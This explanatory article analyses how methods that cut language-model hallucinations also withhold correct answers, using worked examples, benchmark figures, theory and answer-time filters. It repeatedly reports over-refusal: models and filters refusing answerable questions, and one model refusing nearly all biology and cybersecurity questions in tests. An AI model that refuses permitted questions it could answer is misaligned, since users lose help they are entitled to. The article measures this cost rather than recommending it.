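# Precision, recall and refusal: why reducing hallucinations costs correct answers, and when the cost is worth paying

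## Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People now use these programs to look things up, and some of the answers they get are fluent, specific and false. Researchers call these answers hallucinations. Many of the methods that reduce them make the model say "I don't know" to questions where it would earlier have guessed. The remaining answers are right more often, but some of the guesses would have been right too, so fewer questions get a right answer. The apparent size of that loss depends partly on how it is measured, and the measures used in the literature disagree.

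A system can respond to a factual question with a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. In a refusal, which many papers call an abstention, the system declines to answer because its estimated chance of being right is too low. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions that uses this division. A question was included only if two human annotators independently arrived at the same answer. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), another benchmark, keeps the same grades, as do the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its parameters.

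The boundaries between the grades are less clear than their names suggest. In SimpleQA, a false claim makes a response incorrect even if it is hedged, as when a response names the right footballer but adds that another man may have scored as well. Incomplete answers are harder to grade. If a response is true but lacks some of the detail in the reference answer, the written definition of Wei and colleagues counts it as not attempted. The *Cortex* instructions count it as incorrect, unless it is too vague to make a claim. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, has a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that come close. A difference of a few points between the refusal rates in two papers may therefore come from the graders' instructions rather than the models.

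### Counting the outcomes

In a hypothetical test, a model is given 1,000 questions that all have answers. The questions fall into three groups according to the model's confidence (its estimated chance of being right).

| Group | Questions | Share right if answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 95% | 380 | 20 |
| B | 300 | 70% | 210 | 90 |
| C | 300 | about 37% | 110 | 190 |
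| All | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 300 |

If the model answers everything, it gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. If it refuses group C, it gives 590 right answers, 110 wrong ones and 300 refusals. The policy therefore removes 190 errors and 110 right answers.

| Measure | Definition | Answering everything | Refusing group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (right + wrong) ÷ all questions | 100% | 70% |
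| Precision | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 70% | 84% |
| Risk | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 30% | 16% |
| Recall | right ÷ all questions | 70% | 59% |
| Over-refusals | refusals where the answer would have been right | 0 | 110 |

Precision rises by 14 points and recall falls by 11. Real systems show the reverse pattern when they become less cautious. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that when answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 refuses fewer than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

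Precision and recall go by many names. Precision is "correct given attempted" in SimpleQA, though Wei and colleagues describe that measure as similar to precision but not exactly the same. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on refusal (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), calls it "reliable accuracy". Recall is "overall correct" in SimpleQA and "accuracy" on many leaderboards, a name that a reader could easily take to mean precision. Some benchmarks combine precision and recall into a single score, F1.

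A reader who sees only a model's precision or only its recall can badly misjudge it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 5,000 short questions about the contents of Wikipedia pages. Of the questions they answered, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, got 48% wrong and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 45% wrong, so their precision was similar. But the Llama model refused 83% of all the questions and answered 9% correctly, while GPT-4o refused 4% and answered 53% correctly.

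### Questions that deserve a refusal

Every question in the example has an answer, including the hard ones in group C, but many real questions don't. Wen and colleagues list the main cases: the question is ambiguous or incomplete, its answer is unavailable to any human or model, or the document supplied with it lacks the necessary fact. In these cases, refusing is the right response regardless of what the model has learned.

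Bang and colleagues test this ability separately by asking about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, a name they made by mixing real ones. Any description of the animal is a hallucination. Mixing such questions with answerable ones would also distort recall. If 100 of them were added to the 1,000 in the example, a perfect model, which answers all the real questions and refuses all the invented ones, would have a recall of only 91%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that no model will reach 100% accuracy on real-world questions, because some of them are unanswerable.

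Over-refusal is the opposite case, a refusal that withholds a right answer. Counting over-refusals requires finding out what the model would have answered, because "I don't know" looks the same whether that answer was right or wrong. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after a change that makes it refuse more. If the original model answered a question correctly and the changed model refuses it, the paper counts an unnecessary refusal. This comparison works only for two versions of the same model.

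Other researchers use a broader count. Bang and colleagues treat every refusal of a Wikipedia question as a "false refusal", because they assume the models saw the relevant page in training and should know the answer. The "over-conservativeness score" in the survey by Wen and colleagues also counts every refusal of a question that annotators think the model should answer. By this broader count, refusing group C would produce 300 false refusals instead of 110. The count is a fair measure of how far a model falls short of one that has retained everything it read, but it overstates how many correct answers a refusal policy loses, because it includes the 190 errors that the policy prevented.

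Refusing on safety grounds, as when a user asks for help making a pathogen, is a different decision, because the system may well have the right answer but giving it would be harmful. Test results can mix the two kinds of refusal. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for the model, one of which counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so a low score that counts refusals as failures may reveal little about what the model knows.

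### What a hallucination rate divides by

Most published hallucination rates have the number of wrong answers as the numerator, but their denominators differ. OpenAI divides by all questions. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions, which makes their rate identical to risk. Jackson and colleagues divide by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it refused or got partly right. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of healthcare assistants, also counts refusals as incorrect responses and divides by all incorrect responses.

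For the invented model that refuses group C, these choices give 11%, 16% and 27%. The table also includes two real models that OpenAI compared on SimpleQA in September 2025. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly, got 26% wrong and refused 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and refused 1%. The second and third columns for these models are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

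| System | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ attempted | Wrong ÷ not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, answering everything | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Example, refusing group C | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 26% | 54% | 33% |

The newer model's hallucination rate is about two-thirds lower across all questions and a little over a quarter lower across the questions it attempts, where 54% of its answers are still wrong. Both comparisons are accurate, but the 54% is the relevant figure for a user who has just received an answer.

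A model can lower a hallucination rate calculated over all questions just by refusing more often. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of model-written code that calls for nonexistent software packages, shows this effect by reporting two rates: the share of package mentions that are hallucinated, and the share of all responses with at least one hallucinated package. Refusals, which in this study include responses without usable code, mention no packages, so they lower the second rate but not the first. They made up 1.27% of responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31.51% from GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting. GPT-5.4-mini's rate per response is therefore almost a third lower than it would be if only responses with usable code were counted.

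The rate over questions not answered correctly estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. It is also the easiest of the rates to misread. A model that never refuses and never gives a partially correct answer scores 100%, even if it gets 990 questions out of 1,000 right. In the results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates, 26%, but it answered only 16% of questions correctly. The 26% applies to the other 84% of questions, so the model answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

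Changes in the hallucination rate over time can be just as misleading. Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm behind AA-Omniscience, put the rate at 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. That nine-point rise overstates the decline in performance, because the newer model also answered more questions correctly (67.2% against 65.4%), and each extra right answer shrinks the denominator. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24%. Of the questions Fable 5.1 attempted, it got about a quarter wrong.

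A model can have a very low hallucination rate and still be almost useless. A program that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. On an earlier edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. On the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest recall, 68%.

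The numerator of the hallucination rate occasionally changes too. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives refusals and false answers the same label because it aims to find a correct response where one exists. The paper checks that refusals are only a small proportion of the responses, so the choice has little effect there. The same labelling would give the policy that refuses group C a "hallucination rate" of 41%.

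### Recall over all questions, or over known ones

Recall has a similar ambiguity. Altinisik and colleagues leave out the questions that the model could not have answered correctly anyway, and divide the right answers by the sum of right answers and unnecessary refusals. In the example that is 590 ÷ (590 + 110), or 84%, against 59% over all questions. (That the 84% matches the precision is an accident of the numbers: the model gives 110 wrong answers in groups A and B, and withholds 110 right ones in group C.)

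Altinisik and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, show how much the two figures can differ. The original model answered 77% of a set of trivia questions correctly. They then applied knowledge probing, a method that trains a model to refuse questions it previously got wrong. Afterwards it answered 64.3% correctly and refused another 13.4% that it had earlier answered correctly. Its recall was 64% over all questions and 83% over the known ones.

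The "known" questions include every question the original model answered correctly, and some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. Recall over known questions is still the better measure of how many correct answers were lost to refusals, because it leaves out questions the original model got wrong. It is therefore 100% for any model that never refuses, however little that model knows, so someone deciding whether to rely on Gemma-2-9B for trivia needs the 64% figure instead.

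## Why withholding errors also withholds correct answers

Refusing group C in the 1,000-question example removed 190 errors, but also 110 right answers. Such a policy only withholds answers, so it can never increase the number of right ones. How many right answers the model loses depends on how well its confidence separates them from its wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of a filter

A filter is any method that withholds some of the answers a model would have given. It adds no correct answers, so it can't raise recall, and it lowers recall whenever it withholds a correct one. Precision rises if the withheld answers are correct less often than the remaining ones, falls if they are correct more often, and otherwise stays the same.

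The table shows what happens when different filters withhold 300 of the 1,000 answers in the example.

| Answers withheld | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 300 from group A | 285 | 15 | 59% | 42% |
| 300 at random | about 210 | about 90 | 70% | 49% |
| Group C | 110 | 190 | 84% | 59% |
| All 300 errors | 0 | 300 | 100% | 70% |

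The random filter withholds 210 correct answers without improving precision. Four of these filters have the same refusal rate but very different results, so the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how good the refusals are.

The accuracy of the withheld answers also determines how many right answers the filter loses for each error it avoids. If a share *p* of them is right, the filter loses *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) right answers per error, which is 0.6 in group C, 2.3 in group B and 19 in group A. A system that refuses its least certain answers first therefore loses more right answers for each further error it avoids. If the model refused group B as well as group C, it would give only 20 wrong answers, but its right answers would fall to 380.

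### Calibration and discrimination

To withhold every error without losing any correct answers, a model would need a confidence score that puts every right answer above the threshold and every wrong one below it. Good calibration does not guarantee this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help decide which answers to withhold. On 1,000 questions, a threshold of 60% or lower lets through all 600 right answers and all 400 wrong ones, and any higher threshold blocks them all.

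This model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Every pair ties in the 60% model, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

The model in the 1,000-question example is also perfectly calibrated, since the share of right answers in each group equals the model's confidence in that group, but it discriminates much better. Its 700 right and 300 wrong answers form 210,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 146,300 of them and ties in another 47,400, which gives an AUROC of about 0.81.

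That discrimination is entirely between the groups. Within group C, right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so no threshold can keep the right ones and block the wrong ones. The same problem affects any calibrated score that takes values between 0% and 100%, because a large group of answers with 37% confidence must contain both right and wrong ones. Only a model that was always certain, and always correct to be certain, would avoid this problem.

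### How much discrimination would be enough

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to show how many correct answers can be lost. They generated 25,000 synthetic answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. They drew the scores for right answers from a distribution skewed towards high confidence, Beta(1.8, 1.0), and the scores for wrong answers from one skewed towards low confidence, Beta(1.0, 1.3). They chose these overlapping distributions to resemble the confidence profiles that Nakkiran and colleagues had reported for real models. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any loss would come from the overlap alone. They raised the confidence threshold from 0 to 1 and counted the right and wrong answers that remained at each step.

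The AUROC in this simulation was 0.71. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the right answers. For every 100 questions, the model would go from 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones to about 36 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 59 refusals. About 12% of the answers it still gave would be wrong. Lowering that share to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers, based on a calculation from the two Beta distributions. The 97% figure depends heavily on the shape of the assumed curves at the very top of the confidence scale, where real models may differ.

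Better discrimination reduces the loss, but slowly. Yona and colleagues report that at an AUROC of 0.85, a model would still lose about 28% of its right answers to reach the same 5% target, and that the loss drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The 1,000-question example, with an AUROC of 0.81, starts from a slightly higher error rate but gives a comparable result. To reduce its errors to 5% of all questions, the model would have to refuse all of group C and two-thirds of group B, losing 250 of its 700 right answers, or 36%.

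Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values from published work and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of their sources, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues estimate a model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary in meaning, disregarding differences in wording. This method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. It targets only confabulations, the subset of hallucinations that are arbitrary wrong answers. Savage and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and Kang and colleagues found values of 0.68 to 0.72 when GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies.

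Yona and colleagues describe their simulated AUROC of 0.71 as consistent with the average in the literature, but it is close to the bottom of their own range. The 52% loss of correct answers is therefore pessimistic for a typical question-answering task, though fair for obscure facts like those in biographies. Even the top of the range implies a loss of more than a quarter. These percentages all come from simulated data, and only the AUROC values in the range were measured on real models.

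The paper also conjectures that models may be fundamentally unable to separate truths from errors. Several findings support this. Probes that read a model's internal activations for signs of truthfulness generalise poorly to new kinds of questions. Models make some factual errors with high internal confidence. Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to misbehaviour, which worked for deliberate safety violations but did not carry over to hallucinations.

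Yona and colleagues also plot leading models' results on the SimpleQA Verified benchmark and point out that none combines high recall with high precision. This is weaker evidence for the conjecture, because a model with perfect discrimination but limited knowledge would have 100% precision but only modest recall.

Yona and colleagues discuss the main objection, that models may contain a usable representation of truth that current methods are too crude to extract. They reply that this would require a single representation that works for the whole range of obscure facts, and they doubt one exists. The published AUROC values cannot settle this, because they measure how well existing methods perform, not how much information a model holds. They do show that anyone who deploys one of these methods should expect a substantial loss of correct answers.

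### Facts that follow no pattern

Discrimination matters only because models produce wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. The argument applies even if the text contains no mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues observe that any language model can also be used to classify responses as valid or invalid. The classifier accepts a response if the model assigns it a probability above a cutoff and rejects it otherwise. They prove that the model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid responses and random errors. If valid and invalid responses are hard to tell apart, the model will therefore produce invalid ones. Pretrained models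 rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model whose training data lacks a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's.

For arbitrary facts like these, the paper gives a more specific bound. It assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid response. With a probability of at least 99%,

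*H* ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *H* is the model's hallucination rate, *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text.

If 20% of the birthday facts in a model's training text appear only once, then according to the paper the model can be expected to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The correction terms are small when there is plenty of data. A birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so with a billion training examples the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point. With a million examples they would subtract more than 12 points, making the bound much weaker. Countries' capitals appear many times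 in the training text, so *s* is close to zero and the bound allows a model to make no errors on them.

Facts the model has read only once matter to its error rate, even though it could memorise them, because they indicate how many facts it has never read. According to a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is close to the probability that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the examples are facts that appear only once, about a fifth of future questions will concern facts that the text did not contain.

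The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this. Training cannot depend on answers missing from the data, so the right answers to unseen questions can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. No algorithm can then do better than chance on those questions. The supplement also describes an algorithm that nearly matches the bound by memorising every answer in the training data. On unseen questions, it refuses at the rate refusals appear in the training text and otherwise guesses at random.

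Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because the models' miscalibration also rose.

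The bound is a minimum, and models can hallucinate for other reasons. For example, they often invent references to books and articles, although most real publications appear in several places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

A model can escape the bound if *δ* is large. Kalai and colleagues call *δ* a form of miscalibration, by which they mean a mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to responses and the frequency of those responses in the training text. This is different from the calibration of confidence scores. Suppose a model memorises everything it reads and says "I don't know" to every question it has not seen. Its training text answered many such questions, so the model refuses far more often than the text does. This makes *δ* about as large as *s*, and the bound falls to roughly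 zero. The model's confidence scores may still be perfectly calibrated.

In this idealised setting, refusing also loses few correct answers. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 attempts, so the model would avoid 364 errors for every correct answer it lost. Real models lose far more correct answers because they have no list of what was in their training data. Many of their answers come from partial or unreliable knowledge, as in groups B and C, where guesses are right more often. OpenAI makes a related point in its article about the research, noting that a small model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

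### Consistency and breadth

Another branch of theory studies the trade-off for models that produce text without questions or refusals. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) represents everything that is true as a set of valid statements, called a language. A learning algorithm receives random examples from this set, along with a possibly infinite list of candidate sets that includes the true one but doesn't identify it. The algorithm must then produce valid statements that were not among the examples.

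The paper defines two goals for such an algorithm, consistency and breadth. Given enough examples, a consistent algorithm stops producing statements outside the true set, and an algorithm with breadth can produce every unseen statement in the set. These goals roughly correspond to precision and recall. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a model whose only output is "I am a language model" never hallucinates but has almost no breadth.

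Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that consistency on its own is always achievable in this setting. Their algorithm becomes consistent by giving up breadth as it sees more examples, and they asked whether another algorithm could have both. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most interesting lists of candidates, no model that generates text one token at a time can. (A token is a word or part of a word, and this is how today's language models write.)

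The proof is by contradiction. If an algorithm had both properties, the statements it could produce would eventually match the unseen part of the true set exactly. One could then identify the true set among the candidates by checking which statements the algorithm could produce. But results by Gold and Angluin show that, for most lists of candidates, identifying the true set from valid examples alone is impossible. The difficulty is that no valid example can rule out a candidate that contains the whole true set plus some falsehoods.

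The result still holds under one looser definition of breadth that lets the algorithm miss any finite number of valid statements, provided that its range of outputs eventually stops changing. It no longer holds if the algorithm also sees examples labelled as invalid, which make both consistency and breadth achievable for any countable list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, which includes information about what is wrong.

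The theorem does not give the size of the trade-off. Yona and colleagues describe it as proof that pushing hallucinations below a critical threshold forces a drastic loss of diversity, but it contains no such threshold. Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open problem how much breadth a model must give up at a given hallucination rate. Kleinberg and Wei have since designed an algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a non-trivial fraction of the true set. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), which requires an algorithm to achieve breadth in good time, concludes that the algorithm can minimise hallucination but not eliminate it. For a system that answers questions, a measured AUROC is more informative than these results, but they do show that avoiding falsehoods can conflict with covering the truth even with unlimited training data.

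### Avoidable, but at a cost

OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. But in the same line of research, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, write that "Reducing hallucination often means lower accuracy", where accuracy means recall. When they had four leading models withhold answers that failed a consistency check, the models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

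The two claims are compatible, because one concerns whether a model can avoid errors and the other concerns how many correct answers it loses by doing so. The impossibility results apply only to models that must avoid errors while also reproducing the probabilities of their training text or covering every true statement. Without those requirements, a developer can bring errors as close to zero as desired, but with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, the model will also withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax" and argue that model providers are often unwilling to accept it, which would explain why their models continue to guess. They propose that models give uncertain answers with a suitable warning. This changes what counts as a hallucination, but not how many correct answers a model loses if it withholds the uncertain ones.

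### When recall need not fall

A model can make fewer errors without losing recall if it learns more. Suppose further training, or access to a search engine, raised its accuracy on group C from 37% to 90%. The model could then answer all 1,000 questions and get 860 right. Precision and recall would both be 86%, higher than when the model refused group C. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on factual questions has come from adding knowledge, and much less from models getting better at identifying questions they would answer wrongly.

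Recall can also stay the same between two versions of a model even if the new version withholds more correct answers, because new knowledge can make up for the loss. For example, if the new version learns 110 facts and withholds 110 answers that the old version got right, its recall will be the same as before.

Changes to the training data may help even if they add no facts. Miao and Kearns deliberately made a model overconfident about facts it had already seen by repeating a small part of the training examples, as little as 5%. Hallucinations fell by up to 40%, with a significant reduction in six of the eight configurations tested, and accuracy stayed at its level before the intervention. Ordinary training kept improving accuracy slowly while hallucinations remained high, so the intervention gave up accuracy that the model might otherwise have gained. The experiments used film facts and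 short biographical texts under controlled conditions, and it is unclear how well the method would work for a large commercial model.

Much better discrimination would also protect recall, and could raise it for a system that already refuses some questions. With a better confidence score, the system that refuses group C could give some of the right answers it now withholds. If the same number of refusals covered 250 errors and only 50 right answers, recall would rise from 59% to 65% and precision from 84% to 93%. With perfect discrimination, recall would return to 70%, the same as when the model answers everything.

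## What checks applied at answer time remove

Developers can add a filter to a finished model without retraining it. They can ask the model each question twice, instruct it to refuse when it is unsure, or check its answer before the user receives it. Most of these filters only withhold answers, so they cannot raise recall. Rewriting doubtful answers or supplying the model with documents can raise recall, but both methods also introduce errors that a filter cannot.

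### Asking twice

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time. Kalai and colleagues built a check based on this tendency and ran it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers each question twice, independently, and is then shown the question and both answers and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it refuses.

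The paper reports two scores for each of four models, with and without the check. One is the share of right answers. The other also subtracts a point for every wrong answer, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. The table's wrong-answer shares are calculated this way from published scores rounded to two decimals, so they could be off by about a percentage point.

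| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 55% → 63% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It also removed 14% of the right answers from both Gemini and GPT-5, and 27% from Grok. Gemini's results are very close to what refusing group C produced in the 1,000-question example. Claude Opus 4.5's results changed least, probably because it was already refusing a third of the questions and so made fewer guesses for the check to catch. Kalai and colleagues ran every model on its default settings and caution that this was not a controlled comparison between models.

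With the check, Gemini lost about 0.5 right answers for each error avoided, and GPT-5 lost about 0.2. Gemini lost more because more of its answers were right to begin with. Withholding answers at random would have lost 2.5 right answers per error for Gemini and 1.1 for GPT-5, so the check did nearly five times better than chance on both models.

A system can ask a model the same question twice and withhold the answer if the two responses disagree. The correct answers lost this way are mostly to questions the model gets right only some of the time. Suppose the model answers a question correctly on 70% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Both answers will be right 49% of the time. In another 21% of cases, the first answer is right and the second is wrong, so the system withholds a correct answer. If the model is right on 95% of attempts, this happens less than 5% of the time. Errors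 get through when the model makes the same mistake twice or fails to notice that its answers disagree.

When its two answers disagree, a system can choose between them instead of refusing. In another condition, Kalai and colleagues told the four models that only right answers would count and had each choose the better of its two answers. The share of right answers rose by one or two points for every model. The loss of recall therefore comes from refusing when the answers disagree. Refusing is often still the better choice, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does.

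### Telling the model to refuse

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes much less compute than generating a second answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested such an instruction on three small open models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). The models answered 1,000 questions from two standard datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using five Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. The baseline prompt told them to answer only from the passages. A second prompt also told them to refuse if the passages did not contain enough information.

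In the easiest condition the passages always included the answer, so the models never needed to refuse. The extra instruction still cut the share of questions they answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. It turned 378 answers into refusals, and 45.8% of those answers had been right.

This is only a little better than refusing at random. Without the instruction, 56.9% of the models' answers matched the reference, so about 57% of the answers withheld by a random filter would have been right. If the remaining answers did not change, Setiawan's figures imply that precision rose from about 57% to 59% while recall fell from about 52% to 46%. The models lost more than 0.8 right answers for each error they avoided. That is a worse rate than for any of the four models tested with the consistency check, though the models and questions were different.

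Asking the models to reason about the passages before deciding made them more cautious but not much more discerning. Setiawan replaced two of the five passages with irrelevant ones and looked at questions the models were known to be able to answer. The models refused 2.2% of these under the baseline prompt, 8.7% with the instruction and 11.5% with the instruction plus reasoning.

The instruction is more useful when the passages do not contain the answer. On the Natural Questions items, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of such questions, and the instruction reduced this to 1.0%. The other two models answered fewer than 4% even without the instruction. An instruction to refuse can be worth adding for one model and nearly useless for another, so a developer needs to test it on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

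### Gates outside the model

An instruction works only if the model follows it. A gate is a separate program that scores each answer and blocks those with too little support, whatever the model's own assessment. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared a gate with an instruction on three older OpenAI models. The gate computes a support deficit,

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

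where *A* is the agreement among three answers to the same question, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied documents. The gate blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55. An answer with *A* = 1, *P* = 0.6 and *C* = 0.3 has a deficit of about 0.37, so it passes.

Hintsanen used 50 questions, ten of which were answerable. The rest had missing or contradictory evidence, or came with a demand for a confident answer. With no safeguards, GPT-4o answered when it should have refused on 30% of the 50 questions, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 38%. The instruction reduced both figures to zero, but each model then refused one of the ten answerable questions. The gate blocked none of the answerable questions, but it still let through answers to 18% to 20% of the 50 questions when the model should have refused.

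Most of the answers that the gate missed involved contradictory evidence. When two sources disagreed, both models usually picked one and repeated its claim consistently. The claim also appeared in the documents, so all three signals were high, and the gate passed seven of these ten answers. Hintsanen also combined the methods, refusing whenever either the model or the gate did. This caught the contradictions but still refused unnecessarily when the instruction made the model do so, as any system that refuses on either signal will.

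The study had only ten answerable questions, too few to estimate precisely how often either method over-refuses. One refusal in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and no refusals in ten with a rate as high as 31%. The study is therefore more useful for showing how each method fails than for estimating failure rates.

A gate's value depends greatly on whether the system must answer from documents or can answer from memory. Hintsanen also gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, without any documents, and counted every answer as a hallucination, true or not. The gate blocked 98% to 100% of the answers, while GPT-3.5-turbo, following the instruction alone, refused only 62%. That is a success for a system that must answer from documents, but *C* is always zero when there are no documents. A gate that blocks nearly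 everything would make a system that answers from memory useless.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Withholding a long answer because one sentence is doubtful wastes the rest of it. A system can instead delete only the doubtful parts. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto introduced a statistical method for doing this, called conformal factuality, which splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold.

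The developer sets the threshold using a sample of answers whose claims people have already checked. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would delete every false claim. With 100 answers and a 90% target, the method uses the 91st lowest of these thresholds. After filtering at that threshold, a new answer of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. Because the guarantee covers only the claims that remain, an answer with every claim deleted also satisfies it, so the method can meet any target by deleting enough claims.

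*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much true content deletion removes from clinical summaries, although without the statistical guarantee. The study had two models summarise doctor-patient conversations and radiology reports. It scored each summary sentence using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. A summary sentence probably has a basis in the source if the weights concentrate on one source sentence, but the model may have made it up if they are spread thinly. The system withholds the lowest-scoring sentences and passes them to a clinician for review.

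HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with additional medical training, wrote 3,000 sentences, of which 61.7% were faithful to the source. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% raised the faithful share of the remaining sentences to 72.6%. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Sentences shown | Faithful, of those shown | Faithful sentences withheld | Unfaithful sentences withheld | Faithful lost per unfaithful removed, since the row above |
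|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.7% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 80% | 72.6% | 108 | 492 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 76.8% | 468 | 732 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 80.4% | 885 | 915 | 2.3 |

The first 600 deletions are worthwhile, because fewer than one in five of the withheld sentences was faithful. Most of the next 600 sentences withheld were faithful. When the system shows only 40% of the sentences, it has withheld almost half of the faithful ones, and a fifth of the sentences it shows are still unfaithful.

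Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, started at nearly the same level, with 62.2% of its sentences faithful, but the method barely helped. Faithfulness rose to only 64% or 65% when the system withheld a moderate share of sentences. When it showed fewer than 20% of them, faithfulness fell below the starting point, so the highest-scoring sentences were less reliable than average. The attention scores had an AUROC of 0.59 for Qwen, against 0.77 for HuatuoGPT. A simpler score, based on the similarity between each sentence and the source, reached 0.70 on Qwen's summaries, so the poor result was partly due to the attention score.

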